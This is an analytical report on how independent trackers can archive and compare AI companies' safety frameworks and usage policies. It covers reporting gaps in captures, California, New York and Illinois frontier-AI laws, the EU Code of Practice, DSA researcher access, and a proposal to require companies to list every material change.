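The main weakness of saving pages by hand is the long interval between visits. Open Terms Archive's *Impact Statistics* reports that the French consumer association UFC-Que Choisir used the project's records to find that a major online service had removed a mandatory clause from its terms. The association contacted the company 48 hours after the change, and the company restored the clause in under five days. If the shortened terms were online for five days, someone who saved the page once a week would have had about a 29%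 chance of missing them.

Volunteers can shorten the interval between saves by sharing the work. Ten people could each save five pages a day in about ten minutes, covering all fifty, though someone would have to organise them and cover absences. Volunteers in different countries may receive different texts, which can look like revisions, and outsiders have to trust that nobody has altered a file. Having two people save each page independently helps with both problems. The volunteers should open the pages themselves, because if the tracker routed its automated requests through their home connections, it would again be disguising its program.

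### How to report a gap

If nothing works, the tracker should disclose the gap in its record. A notice might read: "We last captured this policy on 3 March 2026 at 12:30 UTC. The server has refused our program since then (code 403). We do not know whether the text has changed." If someone has opened the page in an ordinary browser, the notice should include that too.

Several common labels are misleading. "Removed" and "unavailable" suggest that the company took the page down, and "no changes detected" suggests that the tracker checked the page and found none. "The company is blocking us" may also be unfair, since the cause could be a firewall's default setting.

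If a tracker's last capture before a gap was on 3 March and the next, on 20 April, shows different text, the tracker should report that the company changed the policy between those dates, not on 20 April. If the text is the same, the tracker can report only that the two captures match, because the company could have changed the policy and then restored it. A count of three revisions in 2026 is also misleading if the tracker could read the page for only seven months.

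Open RSS now lets readers subscribe to a feed even if the site blocked Open RSS before it collected any posts. The feed contains only a notice about the block at first, and starts to fill once the site allows access. A policy archive could likewise list documents it has been unable to capture, so that readers know they exist.

### The three state laws

It is harder for a company to refuse access to a document that the law requires it to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical rules on safety frameworks. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

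California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, comply with it, and review it at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term, so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes need a justification.

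The 30 days appear to run from the modification, so a company could work under its new rules for a month before the public sees them. It could also lawfully publish the new text first and the justification later. A tracker that finds a changed framework without a justification should note the date and check again 30 days later before reporting a possible breach.

California also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be part of a system card and must state any general restrictions on using the model, which gives trackers a dated record of some usage rules. This section of the law has no procedure for later edits to the report, although its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover a deceptive edit.

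New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word. An earlier bill, posted by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records and dates of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years, but the replacement doesn't. The replacement also creates a state office that must publish a list of the large developers registered with it, which trackers can use to check whether they are missing a company.

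Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A tracker that finds an unpublished change can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act. California's fines also reach $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Act's framework requirement begins on 1 January 2028, with the same 30-day rule. Developers must also provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This makes the summaries easier to process automatically, but a company could still put them behind a firewall that blocks programs.

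From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the law's entire section on frameworks, including the rule on material modifications, so an auditor should have to check which changes needed a justification and whether the company gave one. An independent archive of old versions would help with that.

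All three states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. None of the laws requires companies to keep old versions online.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 1.3 requires every update to a framework to include a changelog "describing how and why" the company updated it, a version number and the date. Because the rule covers any update, a company can't skip the changelog by deciding that a change is immaterial. A signatory that follows the rule also can't replace a file without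 changing the version number, as Meta did with version 1.1 of its framework. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework based on the code, with a section for the changelog.

Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risks, with an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". They must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, but don't have to publish them. The code has the strictest rule on recording changes, but a company could follow it without showing the changelog to anyone outside the AI Office.

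The table compares the four sets of rules on safety frameworks.

| Rules | Public posting | Old versions | List of changes | Access for automated visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Full framework, with redactions | Not required | Not required; justification within 30 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full framework, with redactions | Not required | Not required; justification within 30 days | Not required |
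| Illinois SB 315, frameworks from January 2028 | Full framework, with redactions; audit report | Not required | Not required; justification within 30 days | Not required; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Summary, when needed to reduce risks | Private records for at least ten years | Changelog saying how and why, which need not be public | Not required; AI Office gets updates within five business days |

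A company that puts its framework behind a CAPTCHA could argue that people can still read it, which is probably enough to meet the requirement to publish it "clearly and conspicuously". The argument would be weaker for a portal where readers must register or ask for approval, but no court appears to have ruled on either.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers stronger rights, but only against online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children. Article 40(12) covers data already public on the service, which is closer to what a tracker needs. Nonprofit researchers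 can use it if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and meet certain other conditions.

Article 40(12) can override a ban on scraping. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting its public data themselves.

Both rights apply only to services the Commission has designated, not to every company that develops AI. They can cover AI features inside a designated service, such as the AI answers in Google Search or Grok's replies on X. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it, however many users it has. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation. Researchers should check the Commission's current list of designated services before relying on either article.

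The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU. A designated service's usage policy fits that purpose fairly well, since it sets out what the company allows on the service. A safety framework on a separate corporate website is harder to fit under Article 40(12), which covers only data that is public on the designated service itself.

### Zhu's proposal to list every material change

A company can comply with the state laws by explaining why it rewrote its framework, and with the EU code by describing the rewrite in general terms. Readers can't learn from either which promises changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text.

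Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework comes close to this proposal, and its gaps help test it. The framework uses nearly the same words as the California law to promise a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The changelog lists version 1, from 19 December 2025, and three revisions. On 2 March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". On 8 June it revised the threshold for models that automate research and development, and another for chemical and biological weapons. On 24 July it revised the automation threshold again.

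These entries have version numbers, dates and reasons, so they probably meet the EU code's standard for a changelog. But none records whether a threshold became stricter or looser. Under Zhu's rules, most of the changes would probably count as only partly announced.

When Zhu collected the documents, the portal held only the July version, so readers couldn't find the answer in the usual way, by comparing the texts. Versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 are the only ones in the study that Zhu knew of but could not retrieve. Anthropic may have taken them down only to stop people relying on outdated rules, and the state laws don't forbid removing them. If Anthropic submitted this framework under the EU code, the AI Office should have all four texts. Otherwise, outsiders need to find someone who saved copies between December and July.

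Contrary to what Zhu writes, a redline wouldn't automatically satisfy all of the proposed duty, because it doesn't identify the direction of a change. Redlines are least useful for a complete rewrite, where they may show little more than one document crossed out and another inserted. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A list pairing each old promise with its replacement would have been most useful for that version.

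A company's justification for a change is also worth keeping, because it helps outsiders tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. But a company can explain some changes at length and leave out others. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive made a public statement about upcoming policy changes. Within hours, Open Terms Archive found that Meta had also rolled back protections against hate speech, which the statement had not focused on.

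The statistical evidence for lists is weaker than Zhu suggests. Across the eight revisions with a company account, the strict silent revision rate had a correlation of −0.58 with the number of items the company listed. Longer lists therefore went with fewer silent changes, but in so small a sample that could be chance. The correlation nearly disappears, at −0.13, when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. Microsoft and OpenAI both published one item for every 3.5 material changes, yet Microsoft's silent revision rate was 86% and OpenAI's was 57%. The content of the items evidently matters more than their number. The better argument for the proposal is that a complete and accurate list would, by definition, identify every change.

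Listing every material change would be a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The eight revisions had an average of 49 material changes each, and the largest had 86, which would take about three working days to list at fifteen minutes per change. A more serious concern is that the requirement would burden companies with detailed frameworks most, since a vague document contains fewer promises to change. Companies might therefore write less detailed ones. Regulators could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum level of detail, but this would be much harder than requiring a list.

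Companies might also comply only formally. Zhu warns that they could publish redlines that mark every edit without flagging the important ones. A long list of changes could also hide a dropped safeguard between two spelling corrections. This would be harder if each entry had to give the old wording, the new wording and whether the change strengthens or weakens the policy, or if editorial changes had to be listed separately.

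Disputes over which changes are material would be harder to avoid. Zhu applies the test to each commitment, while the state laws refer to a modification of the whole framework. Microsoft could reasonably argue that halving the frequency of its reviews didn't materially modify its framework, even though it clearly changed one commitment. The simplest solution is to require companies to list every change to a commitment, material or not, and let readers judge. Whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment can also be disputed. Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced in existing commitments, 54 made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, so the list would need a "mixed" label.

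The proposal is sound, but requiring companies to keep old versions online would be cheaper and should come first. A tracker with both the old and new versions can make its own list of changes and check the company's list against it. New York may not need another law for this, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional publication requirements. The office could require companies to keep every framework they replace at a permanent public address and let programs download it.
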